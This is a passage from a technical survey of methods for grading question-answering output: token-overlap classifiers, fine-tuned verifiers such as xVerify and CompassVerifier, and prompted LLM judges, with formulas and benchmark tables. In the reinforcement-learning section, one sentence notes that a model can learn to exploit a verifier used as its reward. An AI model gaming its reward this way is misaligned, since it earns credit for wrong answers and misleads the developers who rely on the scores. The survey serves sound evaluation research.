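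$$F_1^{\text{token}} = \frac{2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 1}{\tfrac{1}{3} + 1} = 0.5$$

One answer is wrong and the other is right, so any cutoff on token F1 misjudges one of them. Recall can separate them, and so can the first word of the question, which is "how" for one and "when" for the other.

PEDANTS uses both kinds of clue. Two small helper classifiers first estimate which of seven question words (who, why, how, what, when, where, which) describes the question, and which of the seven rules applies. The final verdict comes from logistic regression, a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

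$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(b + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \alpha F_1 + \beta\,\text{precision} + \gamma\,\text{recall} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{t} + \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{r}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are the estimated probabilities of the question types and the rules, $\mathbf{x}$ records which words occur in the question and the two answers (with rare words counting for more), and all the weights are learned in training. $\mathbf{x}$ doesn't record the positions of the words, so it can't link a word in the candidate to a synonym in the reference. In effect, PEDANTS is a token-overlap measure whose cutoff depends on the question. If the question is about saving a phone's battery and the reference is "Dim the screen brightness", PEDANTS tends to reject answers like "Reduce display luminosity".

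Li and colleagues trained on BEM's 9,090 examples plus synthetic ones. They wrote five to ten examples for each rule, had GPT-4 generate about 4,200 more in the same style with verdicts attached, and then had GPT-4 check its own verdicts. When they reviewed 300 of these by hand, mostly examples about numbers, they changed 180 verdicts and discarded 65 examples as invalid. GPT-4 was least accurate on numbers (it tended to treat "2010" as equivalent to "2008-2010"), so the examples not reviewed by hand probably have a lower error rate, but they must still contain errors.

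### Agreement, ranking and cost

Li and colleagues collected human labels, under the same seven rules, for answers from three systems on NQ-open, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several texts) and NarrativeQA (questions about stories). The systems were Flan-T5, an older model that gives short answers, and two wordier LLMs, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5. The classifier agreed with people on 80% to 88.8% of answers, depending on the dataset and the system. The researchers describe this as competitive with GPT-4 and with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a BERT-like network roughly 600 times the classifier's size.

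The 88.8% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from GPT-3.5's answers on NarrativeQA, 95% of which GPT-4 accepted. If people accepted about as many, an evaluator that accepted every answer would have agreed with them more often than the classifier did. Faulty examples in the prompt also handicapped the GPT-4 baseline. One marks "solar energy from sun" wrong where the reference is "solar radiation from sun", although the guidelines list the same pair as correct. Another accepts 2016 as a year in which the Warriors won the championship, but they lost the final that year.

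The classifier improves on string matching most clearly in ranking systems. Comparing three systems pairwise on each of three datasets gives nine pairs. Exact match agrees with GPT-4's order on six of them, token F1 on seven, and the classifier on eight. The GPT-4 scores for the one pair the classifier gets wrong differ by less than half a point.

It is also very cheap. Grading 10,210 answers took these amounts of time:

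| Evaluator | Time | Size | Cost of API calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or token F1 | 2 seconds | none | none |
| Li and colleagues' classifier | 14 seconds, no GPU | 0.8 MB | none |
| RoBERTa | 11 minutes on a GPU | 499 MB | none |
| GPT-4 | 118 minutes | unknown | about $9 |

Li and colleagues have in mind a developer who wants a score after every few hundred training steps. The difference in cost matters more there than when grading a finished system once, for which nine dollars is not much.

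They then widened the evaluation to eight datasets, adding conversational, biomedical and web-search questions, MOCHA, and disputed *Jeopardy!* answers. PEDANTS agreed with people on 90% of the answers it assigned to the alias rule but only 75% of those it assigned to the number rule. More than 80% of the number-rule errors the researchers inspected involved date formats, such as "02/2018" for "Feb, 2018". A few lines of code to put dates in one format would probably help more than extra training data.

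Li and colleagues conclude that rule 7, about correct answers missing from the references, isn't useful because it never came up in the test data. But their helper classifier, which decided which rule applied to each answer, can't recognize a correct answer that isn't in the references, so it would hardly ever choose rule 7 however often such answers occurred. Kamalloo and colleagues' fact-checking showed that they occur fairly often on NQ-open.

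All the evaluators did poorly on the 504 *Jeopardy!* answers, half of which were correct. GPT-4 agreed with the show's experts on 53.2%, PEDANTS's predecessor on 46.4%, and a RoBERTa trained on BEM's data on 40.7%. The set is deliberately skewed against evaluators that rely on word overlap, which should score below 50%, because the correct answers are ones the host first ruled wrong and the wrong answers are those that share the most words with the reference. Judging some of the answers also requires knowledge of the subject. The show's experts accepted "Uranus" as the third-largest planet, where the reference was "Neptune", because Uranus has the larger diameter and Neptune the larger mass.

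### What happens when the answers change

The main weakness of small classifiers is that their accuracy holds only for answers like those in their training data, a problem called distribution shift. For example, the candidate answers in BEM's training data are all short spans that a model copied from a Wikipedia passage.

Li and colleagues tested BEM on ROPES, a reading-comprehension dataset about cause and effect whose answers are often one of two options. BEM agreed with people on 986 of 1,688 answers (58%), while exact match agreed with them on 94%. BEM accepted "less" for "more", "Thursday" for "Wednesday", and "planet B" for "planet A", the same kind of mistake as LERC's "19" for "18". BEM's training on SQuAD included few such examples, because a wrong span from a SQuAD passage is seldom the exact opposite of the right one.

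Long answers from LLMs cause a different problem. The table gives the share of NQ-open answers that each evaluator accepted. All the networks in it are BERT and RoBERTa models that Li and colleagues retrained, once on BEM's 9,090 labels and again with their own synthetic examples and 1,688 labelled ROPES answers added.

| Evaluator | Flan-T5 | LLaMA 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 10.8% | 4.4% | 24.4% |
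| BERT, BEM's labels | 23.1% | 82.8% | 80.2% |
| RoBERTa, BEM's labels | 16.4% | 53.0% | 63.7% |
| BERT, extended data | 28.5% | 69.4% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, extended data | 27.3% | 62.8% | 76.3% |
| Logistic regression, extended data | 22.9% | 42.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | 19.2% | 42.6% | 69.5% |

On Flan-T5's short answers, the two networks trained on BEM's labels are within seven points of each other. On LLaMA 2's answers, they are 30 points apart. The labels don't show how to grade long, chatty answers, so the way each network's architecture and training lead it to grade them is largely arbitrary. BERT even ranks LLaMA 2 above GPT-3.5. With the extended data, the gap between the two networks shrinks to less than seven points, although both still accept far more of LLaMA 2's answers than GPT-4 does.

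More labels of the old kind don't solve this. Li and colleagues also trained their logistic regression on all 23,260 of Bulian and colleagues' ratings and compared it with the version trained on 15,077 mixed examples. On answers from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, the version trained on the larger set agreed with people only 51–64% of the time, compared with 81–89% for the version trained on the mixed set. On Flan-T5's answers, the two versions were within five points on every dataset. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to their well-defined rules. The rules may explain part of it, but the mixed data also contains answers in new styles, and the annotators who supplied the test labels followed the same rules, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

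The most worrying failure is accepting invented detail. Bulian and colleagues warn that a generative model may add a middle name or a more precise date that no source supports, and in a small experiment they found that BEM generally accepts such answers. BEM's training answers were copied from Wikipedia passages, where extra detail is usually true, so accepting more specific answers was a good rule to learn. If the reference is "2009", BEM cannot tell whether "August 3, 2009" is the right day, and neither can PEDANTS, even though its rule 4 excludes contradictions. These lenient errors favour systems that invent details over systems that give only details they can support.

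Classifiers can also be too strict. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, BEM missed nearly half of the correct NQ-open answers that exact match had rejected. Researchers therefore cannot correct for distribution shift by assuming that a classifier is always too lenient, or always too strict, on new material.

### What retraining requires

The remedy is to retrain on answers of the new kind. Fine-tuning LERC took only about 20 minutes on a single GPU, and fine-tuning BEM took even less time. Most of the work is in collecting answers from the systems to be graded, having people label them under one written standard, and keeping some of the labels aside to check the result.

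Training on labels from the target dataset helps. When Chen and colleagues trained LERC on all six MOCHA datasets, including the one it was tested on, its average correlation with human scores rose from 0.755 to 0.816. The gain was largest on MCScript, a set of simple everyday stories, where the correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.82. On CosmosQA, a commonsense dataset, it rose only from 0.85 to 0.86, so it is worth testing a classifier trained on other datasets on a small labelled sample before paying for more labels.

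Synthetic examples can replace some of the labels, but GPT-4's trouble with numbers shows that people still have to check the examples. For human labels, Li and colleagues paid crowdworkers about 2.5 cents an answer. Of the answers that got two labels, 12% got conflicting ones, which the researchers resolved themselves. New labels also go out of date. A classifier retrained on GPT-3.5's answers is fitted to the way a 2023 model writes. When developers move to a model with a different style, they need at least a fresh sample of human labels to check whether the classifier still works.

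## Language models fine-tuned to verify answers

BERT-base can process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is enough for a short answer but not for the output of a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, often with several intermediate results and a correction. Since 2025, researchers have fine-tuned generative language models, the type of model behind chatbots, to grade such output. They usually call these models verifiers. Like BEM, a verifier is a learned evaluator, but it writes its verdict as text.

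### How a generative model becomes an evaluator

A generative model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning turns it into an evaluator by making the right verdict the most probable continuation of a filled-in prompt template. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same template for training and grading. The template starts with instructions and a few rules, for example that mathematically equivalent answers are correct and that a later answer can replace an earlier one. It then gives the question, the system's output and the reference answer, and ends with the word "Judgement:".

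In the training examples, the label "Correct" or "Incorrect" comes after that last word. If $x$ is the filled-in form and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the label, training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is small when the model gives the label a high probability. For a one-token label, a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and a probability of 0.95 gives 0.05. To grade a new answer, a program fills in the form, has the model continue it and reads the verdict from the output. Researchers used the same method to make an evaluator by fine-tuning Llama 2 on EVOUNA's labels.

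A program can also derive a score from the model instead of a plain verdict. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does this with one of the verifiers described below and warns that the score is not a calibrated probability of correctness.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. Parameter-efficient methods leave the original weights alone and train a small addition. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the addition to a weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices:

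$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so training changes 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as $W$ holds. Chen, Yu and colleagues used this rank with QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that also stores the frozen weights in compressed form.

### xVerify

xVerify is a family of 14 verifiers with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, built on existing models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. For the training data, Chen, Yu and colleagues collected 191,600 answers that 19 language models had given to questions from 24 benchmarks, and picked 36,941 for training. GPT-4o labelled each of these twice, with two different prompts. People then checked the harder maths problems and every answer on which GPT-4o's two labels disagreed.

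The researchers added harder examples by rewriting existing ones. They renumbered the options of multiple-choice questions and added irrelevant ones. They also had GPT-4o write three to five equivalent forms of a mathematical answer ("2700" might become "2.7×10^3"), and varied the sentence that states the final answer in over 1,000 ways. This brought the training set to 43,204 examples.

The verifiers were tested on two sets of answers, all labelled by people. The test set has 6,122 answers from the same benchmarks and systems as the training data. The generalization set has 6,468 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, and four of the systems that wrote them are also absent from the training data.

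| Evaluator | Test set | Generalization set | Maths F1, generalization set |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 96.9% | 95.5% | 80.0% |
| xVerify, 7 billion | 97.5% | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| xVerify, 14 billion (Qwen2.5) | 97.2% | 96.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 96.4% | 96.2% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 97.0% | 95.9% | 88.3% |

This result is closer to a draw with GPT-4o than to the win that Chen, Yu and colleagues present. The 7-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4o with reasoning by about 34 answers out of 6,122 on the test set, and the smallest model is clearly weaker on unfamiliar maths. Still, xVerify offers GPT-4o's accuracy from a model that runs on a single GPU, whereas grading the test set once with GPT-4o cost $13, or $20 with reasoning.

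The comparison doesn't include the untuned base models, so it can't show how much of xVerify's accuracy came from the training.

### CompassVerifier

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, did test the base models. They also built a much harder test set, VerifierBench, by filtering more than 1.3 million answers from over 50 models:

1. Three untuned Qwen2.5 models graded each answer. If all three agreed, the researchers discarded the answer as too easy.
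2. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, graded the rest several times with different prompts, reasoning before each verdict. Answers on which it agreed with itself went into the training pool, with its verdict as the label.
3. People labelled about 5,000 of the answers that were still in dispute. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers kept 2,817 as the test set.

The pool supplied 54,420 training examples. Experts then reviewed 5,000 labelled answers and explained why the automatic verdicts had gone wrong. The researchers grouped these explanations into recurring types of error and had DeepSeek-V3 write new examples of each, which added 24,294. The last 18,118 examples teach the verifier to recognize a formula written in a different form. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the variants, and an algebra program checked that they were equivalent. Liu and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes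 on all 96,832 examples.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on VerifierBench | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untuned | 63.8% | 42.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| xVerify-8B | 80.8% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 69.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model's gain of 30 points is very large, but the way the researchers chose the answers exaggerates it. VerifierBench includes only answers on which the untuned Qwen2.5 models disagreed and DeepSeek-V3 then gave inconsistent verdicts, so the untuned models were bound to do badly. An evaluator that rejected every answer would score about 61%, more than untuned Qwen2.5-7B. On a random sample of answers, the untuned models would do far better and the gain from fine-tuning would be smaller.

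Most of the gain came from the ordinary training examples, which alone brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 84.0%. Adding just the formula variants raised this to 86.7%, adding just the error-based examples raised it to 86.4%, and adding both raised it to 87.5%.

CompassVerifier can also return a third verdict, "invalid", for refusals and for answers that break off or repeat endlessly. The table counts these as incorrect. Some of its other rules differ from xVerify's. If a question asks for a simplified formula and the answer is equivalent but not simplified, VerifierBench labels it incorrect, while equivalent answers are correct under xVerify's form. So some of xVerify's errors here come from correctly applying the rule it was given.

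Developers also use verifiers to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, and the verifier's verdicts determine which answers the training reinforces. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its score rose from 2.7% to 8.9% with Math-Verify, a rule-based program that compares formulas, and to 21.2% with CompassVerifier-7B. It rose nearly as much, to 19.6%, with Qwen2.5-32B, which had not been fine-tuned to verify answers. Math-Verify was at a disadvantage because the researchers had left out training problems with whole-number answers, which are the easiest for rules to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters more when the answers are hard to check. A model can learn to exploit any verifier used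 as a reward, because training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

### When a stronger model supplies the labels

GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 produced most of the labels for xVerify and CompassVerifier, mainly because model labels are cheap. Grading xVerify's test set using GPT-4o with reasoning cost about a third of a cent per answer. At that rate, two rounds of labels for the original 36,941 training answers would cost about $240. Li and colleagues paid crowdworkers 2.5 cents per answer to label short answers. At that rate, a single round would cost over $900, and crowdworkers would presumably charge more to check pages of maths.

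Training one model on another's outputs is a form of distillation. *JudgeLM* (2023), whose judge models learned from GPT-4's verdicts, reports that the student can beat its teacher on some benchmarks. This can happen when the teacher's errors are more or less random. If the teacher accepts one wrong answer in twenty, the other nineteen are still labelled correctly, and the easiest pattern for the student to learn is to reject wrong answers. But if the teacher always accepts "2010" where the reference is "2008-2010", as GPT-4 tended to when it labelled examples for PEDANTS, every label of that type is wrong and the student learns the error.

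Liu and colleagues filtered CompassVerifier's training data by keeping answers on which DeepSeek-V3's verdicts agreed, which removes many random errors but leaves the consistent ones. Most of the disputed answers that people labelled turned out to be wrong, and the researchers suspect that LLM judges are biased towards accepting answers. If DeepSeek-V3 has this bias under every prompt, CompassVerifier's training labels have it too. Having people look for recurring errors partly addresses this, since they can spot mistakes that the model makes every time.

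A different problem arises when the same model labels both the training and the test answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) used Nvidia's Nemotron-Super-v1.5 to label about a million training answers and all the test answers. As a check, eleven people supplied 3,212 labels, which agreed with Nemotron's 97.5% of the time. That is good for automatic labels, but an evaluator that has learned Nemotron's mistakes gets credit for repeating them on this test, while one that grades those answers correctly loses points. Differences of a point or two between evaluators therefore mean little.

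### Are fine-tuned judges only narrow classifiers?

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task, and that such a classifier can't replace a strong general model. They studied four judges (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus), all built on Llama models or their descendants with 7 or 13 billion parameters. These judges assess open-ended responses, and usually either choose the better of two or grade one. None was trained specifically to check a short answer against a reference.

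Huang and colleagues first ran each judge on the others' test sets. On its own test, JudgeLM chose the better response in 82.4% of cases, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. On Prometheus's test, which asks for grades, JudgeLM's grades correlated with the labels at only 0.40, compared with 0.86 for Prometheus and 0.74 for GPT-4. Prometheus scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test, or 54.2% when it graded the two responses separately and the researchers compared the grades.

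Changing the data but not the task reduced performance much less. PandaLM's test also involves choosing the better of two responses, and JudgeLM scored 68.2% on it, almost the same as PandaLM's own 69.0%. Auto-J scored higher than both, with 72.2%.

The fine-tuned judges were also easy to mislead. In four adversarial sets of paired responses, the wrong response is more fluent or more detailed than the right one. The judges chose the right one in only 17% to 47% of pairs, depending on the judge and the set, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 chose the right one in 64% to 77%.

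The experiment closest to question answering used HaluEval-QA, where the judge must detect made-up answers. Auto-J got 58.3% right, Prometheus 47.9% and GPT-4 72.5%. Rewriting the prompt to ask specifically about factual accuracy barely changed the scores of Auto-J and Prometheus, which suggests that they had stopped responding to instructions. But GPT-3.5, which was not fine-tuned as a judge, got only 57.5%, so fine-tuning can't fully explain the low scores.

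Huang and colleagues found that adding graded examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. Examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%, and helped GPT-3.5 on one test but not the other. These results weaken the contrast they draw between JudgeLM and general models, which they describe as improving by a large margin with examples.

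Their most direct test of the classifier claim compared three models trained on the same labels. The first was a 7-billion-parameter language model that wrote its verdict, the second was the same model with a classification layer, and the third was DeBERTa, a relative of BERT about one-twentieth the size of the other two. They scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, so the ability to generate text added almost nothing. The three models' predictions were also far more similar to one another than to GPT-4's. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's test, probably because many of the texts there exceed its 512-token limit.

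Huang and colleagues don't recommend giving up on fine-tuned judges. They suggest using one for the cases it is sure about and passing the rest to GPT-4. To measure how unsure a judge is, they take the average entropy of its output,

$$H(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over every token the model could produce. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one token. They then subtract the entropy of the untuned base model, so that what remains reflects the fine-tuning. Passing the less certain half of the cases to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, not far below the 78.9% that GPT-4 got by judging everything.

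### What later tests show

Verifiers trained to use a reference answer are less narrow than the judges of 2023, mostly because their training data is more varied. Liu and colleagues rewrote their training prompts in many ways to get this variety. They tested several verifiers on the hard part of VerifyBench, another 2025 benchmark for grading against references, using that benchmark's own prompt. CompassVerifier-32B dropped from 89.7% to 86.8%, but xVerify, trained on a single form of prompt, no longer followed the instructions at all. Even untuned models can depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B lost about 15 points from the same change.

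New questions and new systems are less of a problem. xVerify's score dropped by at most 1.6 points from its test set to its generalization set. Both xVerify-8B and GPT-4o did far worse on VerifierBench than on xVerify's own data, but xVerify-8B still scored higher than GPT-4o.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained evaluators on seven benchmarks and tested them on those and eight others, so their results allow a closer check. Averaging their figures for each benchmark gives the following agreement with Nemotron's labels.

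| Evaluator | Seven benchmarks used in training | Eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untuned | 59.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | 93.5% | 89.3% |
| EuroBERT (0.2 billion parameters), trained | 95.7% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 93.8% | 92.9% |

The fine-tuned Qwen3 model nearly matches the prompted 14-billion-parameter model on the benchmarks used in training but falls 3.6 points behind on others, so some of what it learned was specific to the training benchmarks. EuroBERT, a newer relative of BERT, beats the fine-tuned Qwen3 model with a third of the parameters and the same amount of training computation. This supports Huang and colleagues' point that generating text adds little to this task. But EuroBERT also performs about as well as a general model roughly 70 times its size on benchmarks it never saw in training, which is harder to reconcile with their conclusion.

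The reference answer probably explains much of the difference. A judge that has to choose between two responses without a reference answer must partly solve the problem itself. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges of this type on answers from older models and tested them on answers from newer ones. The older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and the newer models solved 42% to 50%. All the judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers. Retraining on those answers helped, and the retrained judges could still assess the older answers well. Judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data. A verifier with a reference answer can avoid some of these problems, but it still has to recognize the final answer in whatever style new models write.

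### Verifiers against newer general models

Later verifiers have new abilities. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a verifier to reason briefly before giving its verdict, because a scientific answer can have many equivalent forms. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that reasoning did not help the judges they prompted, perhaps because their benchmarks have simpler answers. CoSineVerifier can use a program to do calculations and convert units.

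In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) compare the published scores of these verifiers with those of GPT-5.4-Mini, a small general model that they prompted to grade the same benchmarks.

| Evaluator | VerifyBench | VerifyBench, hard part | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 92.0% | 83.1% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 90.8% |
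| SCI-Verifier-8B | – | 90.3% | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| CoSineVerifier-4B, with tools | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% | – |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, prompted | 96.3% | 90.3% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| AutoVerifier | 96.8% | 92.4% | 89.9% | 93.1% |

The general model now matches or outperforms the verifiers that beat GPT-4o in 2025. It is well ahead of xVerify on every benchmark and ahead of CompassVerifier on all but VerifierBench, where they are level. Newer specialized verifiers still match or beat the general model, including CoSineVerifier, which has only 4 billion parameters. A small verifier can therefore replace a strong general model for checking answers against references, but it needs retraining with newer data and base models to remain competitive.

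AutoVerifier involves no fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues collected GPT-5.4-Mini's recurring errors on 5,000 labelled examples and used them to write short programs and additions to the prompt. They kept a program only if it caused no new errors on those examples. The additions to the prompt raised average accuracy from 91.0% to 91.3%, and the programs raised it to 93.1%. The programs also decided about a third of the cases without calling the model.

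They write the rules down because correctness labels contain unstated assumptions. For example, $1 + 3.14$ is a wrong answer to an exact problem whose reference is $1 + \pi$, but an acceptable one in an applied problem that expects rounding. A fine-tuned verifier can learn such a rule from its labels, but its developers can't inspect the rule and must retrain the model to change it.

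## Prompting a language model to judge, with and without examples

A prompted judge gets its grading rules from its prompt, which includes at most a handful of labelled answers. Its accuracy can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on the style of the answers it grades.

### A zero-shot call, step by step

Wang and colleagues graded EVOUNA's answers with one of the simplest judge prompts. For each answer, their program did the following:

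1. It wrote a short instruction, which asked whether the answer was correct given the question and the references, and told the judge to reply only "Yes" or "No".
2. It added the question, the references (separated by slashes) and the candidate answer. For the Beijing question, the reference would be "Peking" and the candidate "Jicheng".
3. It sent this text to GPT-3.5 with the temperature set to 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each token, and at 0 the model takes the most probable one.
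4. It read the one-word reply and stored it as the verdict.

Newer prompts are usually longer. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tells GPT-5-mini to act as an expert grader, defines three labels (YES, NO and UNKNOWN), and asks for a label and a one-sentence reason on separate lines. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5.6 Sol return its verdict in JSON, a format that programs can read easily.

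The choice of labels can affect a system's score. Hu and colleagues label responses that don't answer the question UNKNOWN and exclude them from the evaluation. One Llama model refused 5.87% of NQ-open questions before fine-tuning and at most 0.17% afterwards. If a model gets 30% of all questions right and refuses 5.87%, excluding the refusals raises its score to 31.9%. That 1.9-point difference matters because parameter-efficient fine-tuning raised NQ-open accuracy by only 0.4 to 3.1 points in this study.

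The prompt also includes the candidate answer, whose wording can interfere with the instructions. Bing Chat sometimes ended its answers by asking whether the user wanted to know more. Wang and colleagues deleted these questions because the judge might have answered them instead of grading the answer.

### How much the judge may use its own knowledge

Prompts differ on whether the judge may use its own knowledge, such as what Jicheng was. Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin (2024), in *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs*, tell the judge to accept an answer that either its internal knowledge or the references support. One of Thakur and colleagues' prompts tells the judge not to count an answer as a match if matching it to a reference takes world knowledge. Pan and colleagues also forbid outside knowledge.

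Hu and colleagues' prompt is somewhere in between. They ask the judge to compare the answer with the references, but also to reject an answer that adds factual errors. The references don't cover most added details, so the judge has to check those from memory.

Kamalloo and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a question about who lived in Jamestown before the English arrived. The reference is "Uninhabited" and the candidate is "Virginia Algonquians". Their judge wrote three explanations, accepting the candidate in two because Algonquians had lived in the area and rejecting it in the third because it contradicted the reference. The majority verdict was "correct". A fact-checker would probably agree, but the verdict is an error if labels strictly follow the reference.

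### What examples and written reasoning add

The graded answers in a few-shot prompt influence only the reply to that prompt and don't change the model's weights. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. A language model produces text from left to right, so this order lets the verdict depend on the reasoning, whereas reasoning written after the verdict could only justify it.

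Wang and colleagues compared these options on EVOUNA in 2023. For the few-shot prompt, they chose four representative examples by clustering. When testing on Natural Questions, they took the examples from TriviaQA to keep test questions out of the prompt. The table shows agreement with the human labels on Natural Questions. String matching means exact match for FiD's short answers and containment for the other systems' answers.

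| Evaluator | FiD | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 89.7% | 84.8% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| GPT-3.5 judge, zero-shot | 93.6% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 69.5% |
| – told to ignore background information | 93.9% | 82.9% | 80.8% | 79.6% | 65.7% |
| – verdict first, then a reason | 89.6% | 76.2% | 73.3% | 64.3% | 55.6% |
| – reasoning first, then the verdict | 90.2% | 84.0% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 80.4% |
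| – four examples | 93.1% | 84.5% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 75.3% |
| Second human annotator | 96.3% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |

The zero-shot judge did well on FiD's answers, which average about five tokens, and badly on Bing Chat's, which average about fifty. Across all systems, its accuracy fell from 90% on answers of up to 35 tokens to 40% on the longest ones. Length is probably not the only cause, since GPT-4's answers average 40 tokens and the judge was 11 points more accurate on them than on Bing Chat's. Wang and colleagues also blame the extra information and unusual formatting in Bing Chat's answers. On TriviaQA, the judge was also more accurate on FiD's answers (95.7%) than on Bing Chat's (80.9%).

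These errors also distorted the ranking of the five systems. Human annotators accepted 79.9% of Bing Chat's answers on Natural Questions, the highest share of any system. The zero-shot judge accepted only 54.1% of them, the lowest share, and ranked FiD first.

Few-shot prompting gained 5.8 points on Bing Chat's answers, 2.3 on GPT-4's and about one or less on the others, with a small loss on FiD's. Averaged over the five systems, it raised accuracy from 82.1% to 83.9%, which is exactly the average for string matching. Reasoning before the verdict reached 85.0%, but part of that gain is misleading. The reported accuracy and F1 scores make it possible to calculate the two error rates on Bing Chat's answers:

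| Evaluator | Strict error | Lenient error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| Zero-shot | 35% | 12% | 23% |
| Verdict first, then a reason | 54% | 5% | 30% |
| Reasoning first, then the verdict | 17% | 29% | 23% |
| Four examples | 27% | 15% | 21% |

Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict made it more lenient but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on Bing Chat's answers rose by 11 points because four in five were correct, so a more lenient judge was right more often. The zero-shot judge had wrongly rejected few of FiD's answers, and on these answers reasoning roughly doubled the lenient error (accepting wrong answers) and lowered accuracy. The four examples brought a small real improvement, but the judge still did worse than a search for the reference string.

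It isn't clear why asking for a reason after the verdict did so much harm. The judge rejected more than half of Bing Chat's correct answers under that prompt, so perhaps the request for a justification made it look for faults.

In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) used neither examples nor step-by-step prompting because they wanted one prompt for many tasks. They also cite earlier studies in which examples did not significantly help judges. Bad examples, like the faulty ones in Li and colleagues' GPT-4 prompt, can also do harm. Examples seem most useful when the grading standard is hard to state as a rule, or when the judge is a small model that follows instructions poorly.

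### Voting over repeated replies and over several judges

Kamalloo and colleagues wanted small open models to grade as well as GPT-4. They put examples with written explanations in the prompt, had the model judge each answer three times and took the majority verdict, a method called self-consistency. They tested this approach on the 2023 study's human-graded answers from 12 systems to 301 NQ-open questions. The results below are for Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters.

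| Prompt | Replies per answer | Kendall's tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1 | 0.64 |
| Zero-shot | 3 | 0.70 |
| Examples with reasoning | 1 | 0.74 |
| Examples with reasoning | 3 | 0.81 |
| Examples with reasoning | 9 | 0.82 |

Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so Zephyr's rise in tau from 0.64 to 0.81 means it ordered about six more pairs correctly. The examples and the reasoning were always used together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Stronger models had less room to improve, and GPT-4 Turbo's tau rose only from 0.89 to 0.91 with examples, a gain of less than one pair.

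Examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores less accurate. The average score it gave the 12 systems fell from 63.7% without examples to 61.5% with them, further from the human average of 68.9%. It still ranked the systems as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, because it scored all of them too low.

Voting helps when errors are independent. If each of three replies is wrong with probability $p$, and the errors have nothing to do with each other, the majority is wrong with probability

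$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For $p = 0.1$ this is 2.8%. But replies from one model to the same prompt tend to share errors. If the judge mistakes Bidhan Chandra Roy for West Bengal's first chief minister, it will probably do so in all three replies. This may be why nine replies were hardly better than three.

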